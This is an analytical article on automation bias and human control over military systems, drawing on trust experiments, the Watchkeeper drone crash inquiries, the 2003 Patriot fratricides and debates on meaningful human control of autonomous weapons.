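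Participants were also less likely to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be more resistant to bad advice to kill than to bad advice to hold back. That would be reassuring if it held in real strikes, but participants in this task still often deferred to both kinds of advice.

Changing an answer could be reasonable, given what participants knew. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time, believes the robot is right 85% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the participant should expect the robot to be right about 69% of the time, so it makes sense to switch. The participant should also expect about four disagreements in 12 rounds. There were actually six, which is too close to four to show that the robot was useless.

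The experiments therefore show that people readily assume an untested machine is competent. They are weaker evidence that people ignore signs that the machine is wrong, because participants could check its advice only against a fading memory. The experiments also included no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger.

The participants were students and online volunteers rather than drone crews, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". A Reaper crew can usually watch the video again, move the camera or ask an analyst. The experiments are more relevant to a reviewer who sees a target briefly, has to accept or reject a label, and cannot quickly find out whether earlier decisions were right.

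### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared advice from AI with advice from people. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China, they surveyed only people in cities.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on the shapes of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants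 changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

People who knew a little about AI followed its advice more than people who knew almost nothing, but those who knew the most followed it less. The table gives the estimated chance that someone would change their answer after getting advice from AI.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
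| Familiarity (having heard or read about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Willingness to follow the AI peaked at about the average level of the combined measure, so the typical participant was among the most willing. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence, in which people learn enough to be impressed by a technology before they learn its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators trust it too much.

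The differences are modest, however. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the chance that people changed their answers by only about 1.7 percentage points, and the main models explained no more than 2% of the variation in who changed them. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

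The main weakness of the study is that it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was good or bad. People who knew a lot about AI may have become better at spotting its mistakes, or they may just have ignored more of its advice, including the good advice. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%, which supports the first explanation for that group. But only 25 of about 9,000 people reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both quiz questions correctly. Nobody was assigned to learn about AI, so people who already knew more may also have differed in other ways.

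Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think the public would do this task differently from the fairly junior military staff who might do it in practice. A follow-up study gives some reason to think the two groups may differ.

### The same task with military cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft could show that the AI was wrong. This makes the study a better test of that bias than one that relies on a fading memory.

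The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. Both percentages are out of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

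The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The civilians' rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group treated AI advice very differently from human advice.

The cadets take classes on AI and military decisions, which may have helped. But they were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% correct during practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and the statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had done the task three years earlier, before most people had used an AI chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The study therefore can't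 show how much of the difference came from the cadets' training.

The cadet study still comes closest of these studies to testing military operators. Cadets are future officers, but they did ten short rounds on a computer, and most had probably never supervised a drone. A crew eight hours into a night shift may do much worse. The task also couldn't show whether people would fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

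*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, found more open distrust when a machine gave advice about military ethics. Participants often questioned a robot's moral authority, and none said they had followed its advice blindly. People may trust a machine more to identify what is in a picture than to advise them on what to do about it. But accepting a label can also settle the moral question, since an operator who believes a school is a barracks may see nothing wrong with striking it.

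### When most flags are wrong

The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, unlike advice from most real software. The number of mistakes reviewers have to catch depends on both the software's accuracy and how rare real targets are, as an invented example shows.

Suppose software scans 100,000 objects, of which 2,000 (2%) are real targets. It flags 95% of the real targets and only 5% of the other objects, which comes to 1,900 targets and 4,900 other objects. Only about 28% of its flags are correct, because the other objects outnumber the targets by 49 to one.

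If reviewers check every flag and approve 95% of the correct ones, the result depends heavily on how many false flags they reject.

| What reviewers do with false flags | Real targets approved | Other objects approved | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 80% | 1,805 | 980 | 65% |
| Reject 30% | 1,805 | 3,430 | 34% |

Reviewers who reject only 30% of false flags barely improve on the software's 28%. Approval records wouldn't show the difference between these reviewers and better ones, because a person has approved every target in both cases. Even the better reviewers approve 980 objects that aren't targets, so a single review of this kind would be a poor basis for a strike.

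A test of the software can hide the problem if targets are more common in the test than in use. When half the objects in the test set are targets, the same software's flags are correct 95% of the time. An operator who hears that figure and then uses the software where only 2% of objects are targets will trust the flags far too much.

Reviewers also never see the 100 real targets that the software failed to flag. To find them, someone would have to look through 93,200 unflagged objects, and few people would keep doing that for long.

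### Ignoring good advice

False alarms can have the opposite effect and make people ignore a machine when it is right. In the example, nearly three flags in four are false, so a reviewer soon learns to expect a mistake. Suppose the reviewers become so sceptical that they reject 95% of the false flags but also half of the correct ones. They then approve 950 real targets and 245 other objects. The share of approvals that are correct rises to about 79%, but the reviewers miss more than half of the 2,000 real targets.

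Whether this is worse than approving too much depends on what the machine is flagging. Rejecting a correct flag on an enemy vehicle may let the vehicle escape, while ignoring a correct warning that a building is now a school may lead to children's deaths. The sources in the Minab case said that officials had ignored repeated warnings about old intelligence. To understand why, investigators would need to know how often the platform gave the same warning about targets that turned out to be valid, because reviewers learn very little from a warning that appears on almost every target.

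As an example of people ignoring good advice, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. In their experiment, they reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably much too high. The number of rounds analysed matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answers therefore seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice. The experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often people ignored good advice, or show that this was more common than following bad advice.

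Operators can also trust the same machine too little in some ways and too much in others. A crew that has heard many false alarms may respond slowly to the next one but still assume that all is well when the alarm is silent.

### Why better machines can be harder to check

In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that operators of consistently accurate aids get less practice at finding mistakes. A reviewer who checks 40 flags a day sees about 20 mistakes a day if half the flags are wrong. If one in 400 is wrong, the same reviewer sees a mistake about every ten days and may have stopped looking by then.

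The mistakes that remain may also be harder to recognise. Engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first, such as software mistaking a cow for a tank. The rest are more likely to look plausible, such as mistaking a school inside a former military compound for a military site. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that current AI's errors often look like reasonable answers.

Armies still have reason to prefer reliable software. In the invented example, reviewers reject 80% of 4,900 false flags and wrongly approve the other 980. If engineers cut the number of false flags to 490, reviewers could approve every one and still make only half as many mistakes.

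A smaller improvement in the software can increase wrong approvals if it makes reviewers complacent. Suppose engineers halve the false flags to 2,450. Reviewers must still reject more than 60% of them to keep wrong approvals below the previous 980. If they reject only 50%, they approve 1,225 objects that aren't targets, 25% more than with the worse software. An army that upgrades its software therefore has to test its reviewers again, because how well they caught the old version's mistakes may be a poor guide to how well they will catch the new one's.

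## Accidents in which crews misread the automation

Experiments can isolate one weakness, such as complacency, but real accidents usually combine several weaknesses with a fault in the machine, and investigators have to work out which mattered. The British Army's Watchkeeper drone is a good case to study because one inquiry reconstructed a crash from data recorded every twentieth of a second.

Watchkeeper is an unarmed surveillance drone about 6.5 metres long. Britain ordered 54 and had lost five by mid-2018. One of the five, WK006, crashed in Wiltshire, although BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* places all five crashes in mid Wales. In November 2024 Janes reported seven acknowledged losses, while Army Technology's *Watchkeeper life ends early in new wave of UK defence cuts* inferred eight from the 46 aircraft that remained. The fleet had flown close to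 4,000 hours by then, or about 500 to 570 hours for each loss.

The government first planned to withdraw Watchkeeper from March 2025, then extended its service to March 2027, according to The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025). Janes reported that Watchkeeper's replacement, the Tekever AR5, was due to start arriving in late 2026.

The armed forces hold an inquiry when they lose a drone, but seldom when a crew works out what a strange message means and lands safely. The Watchkeeper inquiries can therefore show how a misunderstanding leads to a crash, but not how often a crew's knowledge prevented one.

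### How a Watchkeeper lands

A Reaper pilot can take over with a stick, but a Watchkeeper pilot can't. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the computer on board has full authority over the flying controls. The crew send it commands such as "land" or "abort", and it works out how to move the control surfaces. A normal landing has six steps:

1. At the last waypoint of the return route, called the connect point, the computer lowers the flaps, slows the drone to about 55 knots and switches on two laser altimeters, which measure height above the ground.
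2. It steers the drone onto a descent path of three degrees.
3. Nearer the runway, it uses the laser readings to correct its estimate of height.
4. At seven metres, it makes the descent shallower and lines the drone up with the runway.
5. At one metre, it starts checking for touchdown.
6. Once it has registered touchdown and ruled out a bounce, it pushes the nose down so that the front wheel grips, and sets the engine to idle. A hook then catches a cable across the runway.

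The computer must detect touchdown correctly, because pushing the nose down is safe on the ground but disastrous in the air. Watchkeeper has no switch on its main wheels to detect touchdown. Engineers tried one on a prototype, but the same kind of switch had sometimes failed on an earlier drone, and rough landing strips were likely to damage it. The manufacturer, Thales, chose to rely on software instead. Watchkeeper has a switch on its nose wheel that keeps the radar and a powerful laser from operating on the ground, but the landing software doesn't use it.

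The software registers touchdown when the following is true for a tenth of a second:

A − q > 7

A is a measure of vertical acceleration, and q is how fast the nose is rising or dropping, in degrees per second, and is negative when the nose is dropping. In a real landing, the main wheels hit the runway with a jolt and the nose then drops, so the result is large. But a drone that drops its nose quickly in the air can produce the same result. For example, if A is −4 and q is −12, the result is 8, and the software registers a touchdown that hasn't happened.

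Several safeguards are meant to catch such mistakes. The computer normally ignores the test until the drone is within a metre of the ground. It also abandons the landing if the drone doesn't start its landing roll within 2.8 seconds after the touchdown checks begin. In all, the inquiry lists 20 conditions that make the computer abort a landing and fly another circuit.

Crews can switch off 12 of these individually, or all of them at once with "master override". The computer then keeps flying the drone, although the setting's name suggests that the crew are taking control. It no longer abandons a landing when something is wrong, but the crew can still abort by hand.

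Less obviously, master override also changes how the computer responds if the two laser altimeters fail or disagree late in the approach. The computer stops using them and starts checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of one, to allow for errors in its other height measurements.

### WK031: a false touchdown in turbulence

On 16 October 2014, civilian operators were flying the Watchkeeper drone WK031 from West Wales Airport on a training flight. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that they ended the flight after 90 minutes because thunderstorms were forecast. They worried that the laser altimeters would give poor readings over a wet runway and that the computer would then abort the landing. They first switched off the function that aborts a landing when the altimeters disagree, then selected master override.

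As WK031 came in, the computer began checking for touchdown at 20 metres. Turbulence shook the drone enough to satisfy the check, so the computer registered a landing while the drone was still 10 to 15 feet up. It then pushed the nose down, and the drone dived into the ground. The crew's display showed that the drone had landed, and they learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency. They then tried to cut the engine, which had no effect.

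Because the checks started early, the turbulence had more than ten times as long to produce a false touchdown. At 55 knots with no wind, a Watchkeeper on its normal descent spends about 18 seconds in the last 20 metres and a little over a second in the last metre.

The crew knew quite a lot about the system. They had foreseen a problem with the altimeters, and nearby thunderstorms gave them a sensible reason to avoid an extra circuit. They used the override to prevent a particular abort, but apparently did not know that doing so could make a false touchdown more likely. To know that, they would have had to understand how the override, the altimeters and the touchdown test affected one another.

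Crews had little useful guidance on the overrides. Errors in the training material had contributed to delays in the Watchkeeper programme before 2014. A Thales presentation recommended master override for cases where another circuit could put lives at greater risk, but it was given in March 2015, five months after the crash. Later that year, the manuals still contained conflicting instructions on when to use the overrides. Two of the individual overrides also had their labels swapped, so the one called "altitude deviation" switched off the abort for flying too close to the ground. The Defence Safety Authority describes the swap as a known problem.

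### WK006: the same error in cloud

Watchkeeper WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down, in Wiltshire, on 2 November 2015. The pilot and the payload operator, who controls the sensors, had finished their course nearly three weeks earlier and had each flown the type for fewer than 50 hours. The captain, an instructor, had flown it for 92. They launched the drone in fog with visibility of 150 metres, partly because the captain wanted to show the other two what the radar could do in bad weather. When they brought it back to land that afternoon, the cloud was still below 100 feet.

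At the connect point the drone was about 110 metres up, well beyond the laser altimeters' reliable range of 30 to 50 metres. Their beams reflected off the cloud just below the drone, so they gave heights of less than a metre. The computer did not compare these readings with its other height measurements, so it started checking for touchdown. It should still have aborted for being too close to the ground, but the crew had switched off that abort, as their reference cards told them to do in low cloud.

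| Approach | Laser heights | What the computer registered | What the crew saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 m and 0.85 m | No touchdown before the time limit | "Land status timeout" | Automatic abort |
| Second | 0.25 m and 0.78 m | Touchdown, then a bounce | "Air jump", then "land status timeout" | Automatic abort |
| Third | 0.34 m and 0.94 m | Touchdown, a bounce, then "on ground" at 325 feet | The same two messages | No abort, because of master override |

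The drone was above its descent path when it reached the connect point, so the computer lowered the nose sharply to reach the path. On the second and third approaches, this movement met the criteria for detecting touchdown.

The crew selected master override nearly three minutes after the second abort. On the third approach, the drone flew normally for 57 seconds with its status recorded as "on ground", because the computer doesn't act on that status until the drone descends to seven metres. At that height, the computer went straight to the steps that follow a landing. The drone hit the runway 1.7 seconds later with its nose 35 degrees down.

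Nobody could have recovered the drone in those 1.7 seconds, but the crew had a good clue several minutes earlier in the "air jump" status. It means the computer has registered a bounce, which is impossible for a drone more than 300 feet up. A crew who knew this could have worked out that the touchdown test was giving false results and that master override would remove the protection against them. Even on the last approach, the crew had almost a minute to abort by hand, which would have reset the status to "in air".

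It's much less clear that the crew could have been expected to know this. To explain the crash, the inquiry panel needed a description of the landing logic from a document belonging to Elbit, which supplied the aircraft. The panel could read it only under the supervision of two of the companies involved. The messages on the crew's screens were not very informative either. "Land status timeout" indicated that a time limit had expired, but not that the computer had been looking for the runway inside a cloud. Crews are supposed to use the reason for an abort to decide whether an override is appropriate, which they can't do if they don't understand the reason.

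The panel named three direct causes: the cloud, the use of laser heights at the connect point, and flawed software. It considered the decision to fly in that weather a contributory factor and recommended changing the software so that it could not register a landing in the air.

The crew also faced no emergency that required them to land at once. The drone had taken off with enough fuel for about 14 hours and had used less than five hours' worth. The captain felt pressure to land before the crew's permitted working hours ran out, but about three hours remained. The crew thought air traffic control was becoming annoyed with them, though the panel heard no sign of this in the recordings. Darkness was a better reason to hurry, since the ground team was out of practice at working at night. But the crew did not discuss waiting for a gap in the cloud or ask the forecasters whether one was likely.

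The officer responsible for authorising the flight was in the control station and discussed the problem with the crew. According to the Defence Safety Authority (2016), this officer did not put on a headset and so could not fully discuss or assess their plan. The officer had attended a general course for the role but not the artillery's own briefing day. To catch a crew's mistake, a second person must hear what they are planning and understand the system well enough to question them.

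WK031 had crashed for much the same reason a year earlier, with the same override selected. The Army resumed flying in March 2015, and in June Thales wrote a technical note on possible modifications. The findings of the first inquiry, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), became public in August 2016, nine months after WK006 crashed. After the second crash, the head of the Defence Safety Authority said Watchkeeper should no longer count as an "all-weather" aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*.

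### Two more crashes in 2017

Two Watchkeepers crashed within two months in early 2017. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry into the Loss of Watchkeeper Unmanned Air Vehicle (WK 042)* (2019) covers the crash north of West Wales Airport on 3 February, and its *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) covers the crash on 24 March. Janes reported that investigators found shortcomings in the flight-control system and in Watchkeeper's ability to operate in the cold.

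Lieutenant General Richard Felton, who had run the safety authority, blamed the manufacturer, Thales, and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". Any such gap would have limited what they could teach its crews. He also criticised them for making little use of simulation and recorded data, and for giving crews a "disproportionate level of complexity".

More complex systems also produce more warnings, some of which turn out not to matter. On WK006's last flight, both air temperature sensors failed during the climb, and the warning stayed on the screen for more than three hours. The crew looked up the warning and carried on, and the sensor failure had no part in the crash. But crews who often fly with a warning showing may find it harder to tell when one is serious.

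### WK050: a landing the computer missed

On 13 June 2018, WK050 touched down at West Wales Airport beyond its planned landing point and veered to the right. This time the computer did not register that the drone had landed. As the drone neared the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing, increased the engine's power and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at a height of about 12 metres. The drone glided across a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point, less than a mile from a school that was holding a sports day.

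The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report on this crash after a freedom of information request. According to BBC News, the report concluded that cutting the engine caused the crash. If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have flown another circuit and they could have tried to land again.

Once the computer has registered a landing and the drone is rolling, it keeps the drone on the ground until the cable stops it. Before that point, an abort makes the drone take off again. WK050 was on the runway, but its computer was still at the earlier stage, so climbing was its normal response, though it would have looked alarming to anyone who had just watched the drone land. If the pilot thought the computer had registered the landing, this would be a clear case of mode confusion, in which the climb seemed like a serious fault and cutting the engine seemed like a way to stop it.

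The pilot had very little time to work this out. If the drone climbed at two or three metres a second, it reached 12 metres in four to six seconds. A pilot could decide correctly that quickly only if they already knew that the computer might fail to detect a landing and what it would do next.

The three landing accidents show that a touchdown test is difficult to design. A stricter test makes the computer less likely to register a landing while the aircraft is still in the air, but more likely to miss a real one. It isn't clear whether changes made after the earlier crashes contributed to the loss of WK050.

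### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing the two men in the Tornado and the pilot of the F-18. Patriot fires missiles from the ground, but its operators supervise automation from a control station, as drone crews do.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a detailed account of what went wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and took part in the Army's study of the shootings. He counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

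In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it needed to act extremely fast and was unlikely to meet friendly aircraft. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

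When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use its automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to control each step. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but could not persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training to be more cautious. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

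In the first shooting, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence without anyone else's permission. Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was supposed to give people a second look at each target.

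In the second shooting, radar interference made Patriot show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, wanted to prepare to fire and gave a routine order: "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the precaution of keeping the launchers on standby had stopped them from firing. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

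The interceptor flew to where the missile was supposed to be and switched on its own seeker, which found the F-18. Hawley doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had shot at an aircraft.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after the launch, saying there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The evidence may well have been there, but that doesn't mean anyone could have found it, understood it and acted on it before the interceptor arrived. The order is a stronger basis for criticism, because the director could have checked the batteries' mode before any target appeared. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the mode or, under pressure, forgot what it meant.

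Hawley blames the Army for most of this. It had told crews to trust the system without question, and its training consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills". Crews qualified by following procedures correctly and had little practice at deciding whether the system was wrong. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone at the controls can stop it.

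Hawley had warned of these problems 11 years earlier, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the Army should have listened. But he is careful about the limits of such warnings, and thinks specialists are good at predicting the kinds of error that automation will cause but bad at predicting when or how often they will happen.

After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could arrive before the Air Force gave permission. The units did not fire again during the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question how the system had classified a target.

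### Whether "operator error" explains these accidents

Most of these accidents came shortly after an operator's action, but calling them operator error is useful only if a competent crew could have known better and had time to act. The table gives the most useful information each crew could have known. The time listed for the Tornado is the general figure for Patriot operators in the Iraq war.

| Accident | What the crew needed to know | Time to use it |
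|---|---|---|
| WK031 | Master override could start the touchdown checks at 20 metres | Any time before the landing, but probably under two seconds once the nose dropped |
| WK006 | "Air jump" at 300 feet meant that the touchdown test was wrong | Nearly three minutes before selecting the override, then almost a minute on the last approach |
| WK050 | The computer had missed the landing and would fly another circuit | Perhaps four to six seconds |
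| Tornado | Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile | About 15 seconds |
| F-18 | In automatic mode, making a launcher ready would fire it | Any time before the order |

WK050 is the clearest case of a crew misreading the automation, because the drone would have survived if the pilot had not intervened. Even so, the pilot was reacting within seconds to a software error. The description is least fair to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They followed the rules, trusted the system as the Army had taught them to, and had only a few seconds to question it.

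WK031 and WK006 are harder to judge. Both crews removed protections that they did not fully understand, and the WK006 crew did so after two unexplained aborts, with plenty of fuel left. That crew would have been wiser to find out why the computer was aborting before switching off the abort. But a civilian crew and an Army crew made the same choice a year apart. When different crews make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be their training, their manuals or the design of the system than individual carelessness.

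Telling operators to trust automation more, or to trust it less, would have helped in some of these cases and made others worse. Automatic aborts had protected the Watchkeeper drone WK006 twice before its crew switched them off, and another abort would have saved a second Watchkeeper, WK050, if the pilot had not cut the engine. In the Patriot shootings, however, the crews needed to stop the machine. Operators need to know which automatic actions are reliable, and under what conditions.

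Calling an accident operator error can also draw attention away from the people who designed and bought the system. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, includes the Patriot shootings and the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain with an oil tanker among its four cases. The collision killed 10 sailors. The US Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

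Hawley similarly argues that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and tests it with operators near the end, when there is little time or money to change the design. In 2017, 14 years after the shootings, he reported that Patriot crews were still having similar incidents in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

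## What control over a lethal decision requires of the operator

The Patriot crews could stop their system from firing, but as Hawley argued, that alone didn't put them in control. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have spent more than a decade trying to say what else an operator needs, and they usually call it meaningful human control.

### From a phrase to five abilities

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in a 2013 report. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco lists the report's three elements:

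1. Information: operators and planners need to know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why anyone or anything has suggested a particular object as a target.
2. Action: a person has to start the attack by doing something.
3. Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the result.

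Trabucco criticizes all three. She argues that the first adds nothing because the law of war already requires attackers to inform themselves, that the second gives up the speed that makes an autonomous weapon worth having, and that the third applies after an attack and doesn't change how the weapon behaves. Her first objection is the weakest, because a general duty to be informed doesn't specify how much an operator must know about a particular program. In her third, she overlooks the possibility that people take more care over decisions they expect to answer for.

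A more basic problem is that someone who understands nothing about the weapon can still press the button. In a 2016 background paper, Richard Moyes of Article 36 called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about it for the user, and human judgement early enough to make a difference.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A drone fails this condition if its users want to spare civilians but its software can't detect them.

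The second condition, called tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who knows the software but thinks that only the army is responsible doesn't meet the condition, and neither does an officer who accepts responsibility for a weapon without understanding it.

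These accounts suggest five abilities that an army could check for a particular operator and weapon.

| Ability | What the operator must be able to do | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon's limits | Predict the conditions in which it is likely to fail | The operator knows the commands but can't name anything the software tends to mistake for a target |
| Knowing the situation | Describe what is at the target now, and how old that information is | The operator can't say when the latest picture was taken |
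| Having time | Finish the necessary checks before the decision is due | Checks get shorter whenever the queue gets longer |
| Being free to refuse | Reject or delay a target without suffering for it | Nobody in the unit can remember a refusal that a commander accepted |
| Being able to stop the attack | Send a command that reaches the weapon in time | Nobody has tried the stop command over a slow or failing link |

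An operator needs all five at once. If each were present in 90% of decisions, independently of the others, all five would be present in only 59%. They probably aren't independent, since an operator who is short of time is also likely to know less about the situation.

Training can supply most of the first ability and part of the second. The other three depend heavily on staffing, orders and engineering, so a highly competent operator may still have very little control. Operators can also have the time and means to intervene but not know they need to, as happened at Boscombe Down, where the Watchkeeper crew had almost a minute to abort the last landing and a command that would have done it.

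Freedom to refuse is the hardest of the five to check. Soldiers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but an operator who thinks a building might be a school usually can't prove it. Most such doubts will have no effect if the operator has to prove that the target is wrong. Requiring the person who proposes the target to show that it is right would make a doubt enough to delay the strike until someone checks. The reported dismissal of warnings before the Minab strike suggests that it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof.

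### A time budget for checking targets

Time is the easiest of the five to calculate. Suppose software proposes 20 targets an hour and a proper check takes eight minutes. Each hour then brings 160 minutes of checking, which needs 160/60, or 2.67, reviewers working without pause. More generally:

reviewers = (targets per hour × minutes per check) / (60 × share of time spent checking)

Reviewers can't check targets for a whole shift without a pause. The studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If reviewers spend 70% of their time checking, the number needed rises to 3.8, or four people on duty. If a second person has to check every target independently, it rises to 7.6, or eight people.

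Suppose the army provides only two reviewers, and they never pause. At eight minutes per check, they can check 15 targets an hour, so the backlog grows by five an hour and reaches 40 by the end of an eight-hour shift. The commander can drop some targets or find more reviewers. Otherwise, the reviewers can keep up only by cutting each check to six minutes.

Averages also understate the delay when many targets arrive at once. If ten targets arrive together and three reviewers share them, the first three decisions come after eight minutes and the last after 32. A bridge will still be there by then, but a car will probably have moved. More reviewers would shorten the queue, but an eight-minute check would still be too slow for a target that will disappear in five. The army then has to accept a weaker check or let the target go.

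The eight-minute figure is invented. An army would have to measure the real one by testing how long reviewers need to reach a required level of accuracy on cases where the answer is known. Timing reviewers at work isn't enough, because reviewers who approve everything are very quick.

### Weapons that act in seconds

Trabucco's article opens with a fictional strike that shows how a right to intervene can be of little use. A future Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that it will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests authorisation to strike, but while its operators are still deliberating, it fires by itself with one second left and kills six non-combatants.

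If it takes four seconds to notice and read the request, and one second for the answer to reach the drone, the operators have ten seconds to decide. They can't check much in that time, so what the drone does if they don't answer matters most. Slow operators lose a target if the drone holds fire, but if it fires, as in Trabucco's story, they have in effect approved a strike they were still trying to assess.

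Some attacks leave the crew no time even to veto the system's response. A missile detected six kilometres from a ship and flying at 300 metres a second will arrive in 20 seconds. If several come at once, the crew can't consider them individually. The important human decision is whether to switch on the automatic defence. To make it well, the crew need to know which friendly or civilian aircraft could enter the area while the system is on, and they must switch it off if that changes.

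The US Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and aircraft from attacks of this kind, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. However, a stronger reason to act quickly doesn't make the system better at telling a missile from an aircraft, and the Patriot crews were also defending themselves.

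### When the link fails

An operator who loses the link can no longer stop an attack and usually has no current knowledge of the situation. Limits set before launch then have to replace some of that lost control. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), lists limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also suggests mechanisms that make a weapon deactivate or destroy itself.

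A target can become unacceptable to strike after an operator has approved it. Suppose an operator approves a strike on a lorry on an empty road, and the link then fails. At 60 kilometres an hour, the lorry will travel a kilometre in a minute, perhaps into a village. One solution is to let the approval expire. If it lasts 20 seconds, the lorry can travel only about 330 metres before the drone has to break off or get a new approval.

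But an enemy who learned the rule could defeat the drone by jamming it for slightly longer than 20 seconds. Commanders therefore have a reason to want approvals that last longer or never expire, especially where jamming is heavy. How long an approval can safely last depends on how fast the target and the people around it can move, so an approval to hit a bridge at night could reasonably last longer than one to hit a lorry.

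The Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when communications failed. The 2023 version has no separate rule on this and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure. The change removes a clear requirement that engineers could test, though it may matter little in law, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and normally need senior approval.

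### Judgement at the moment of attack or earlier

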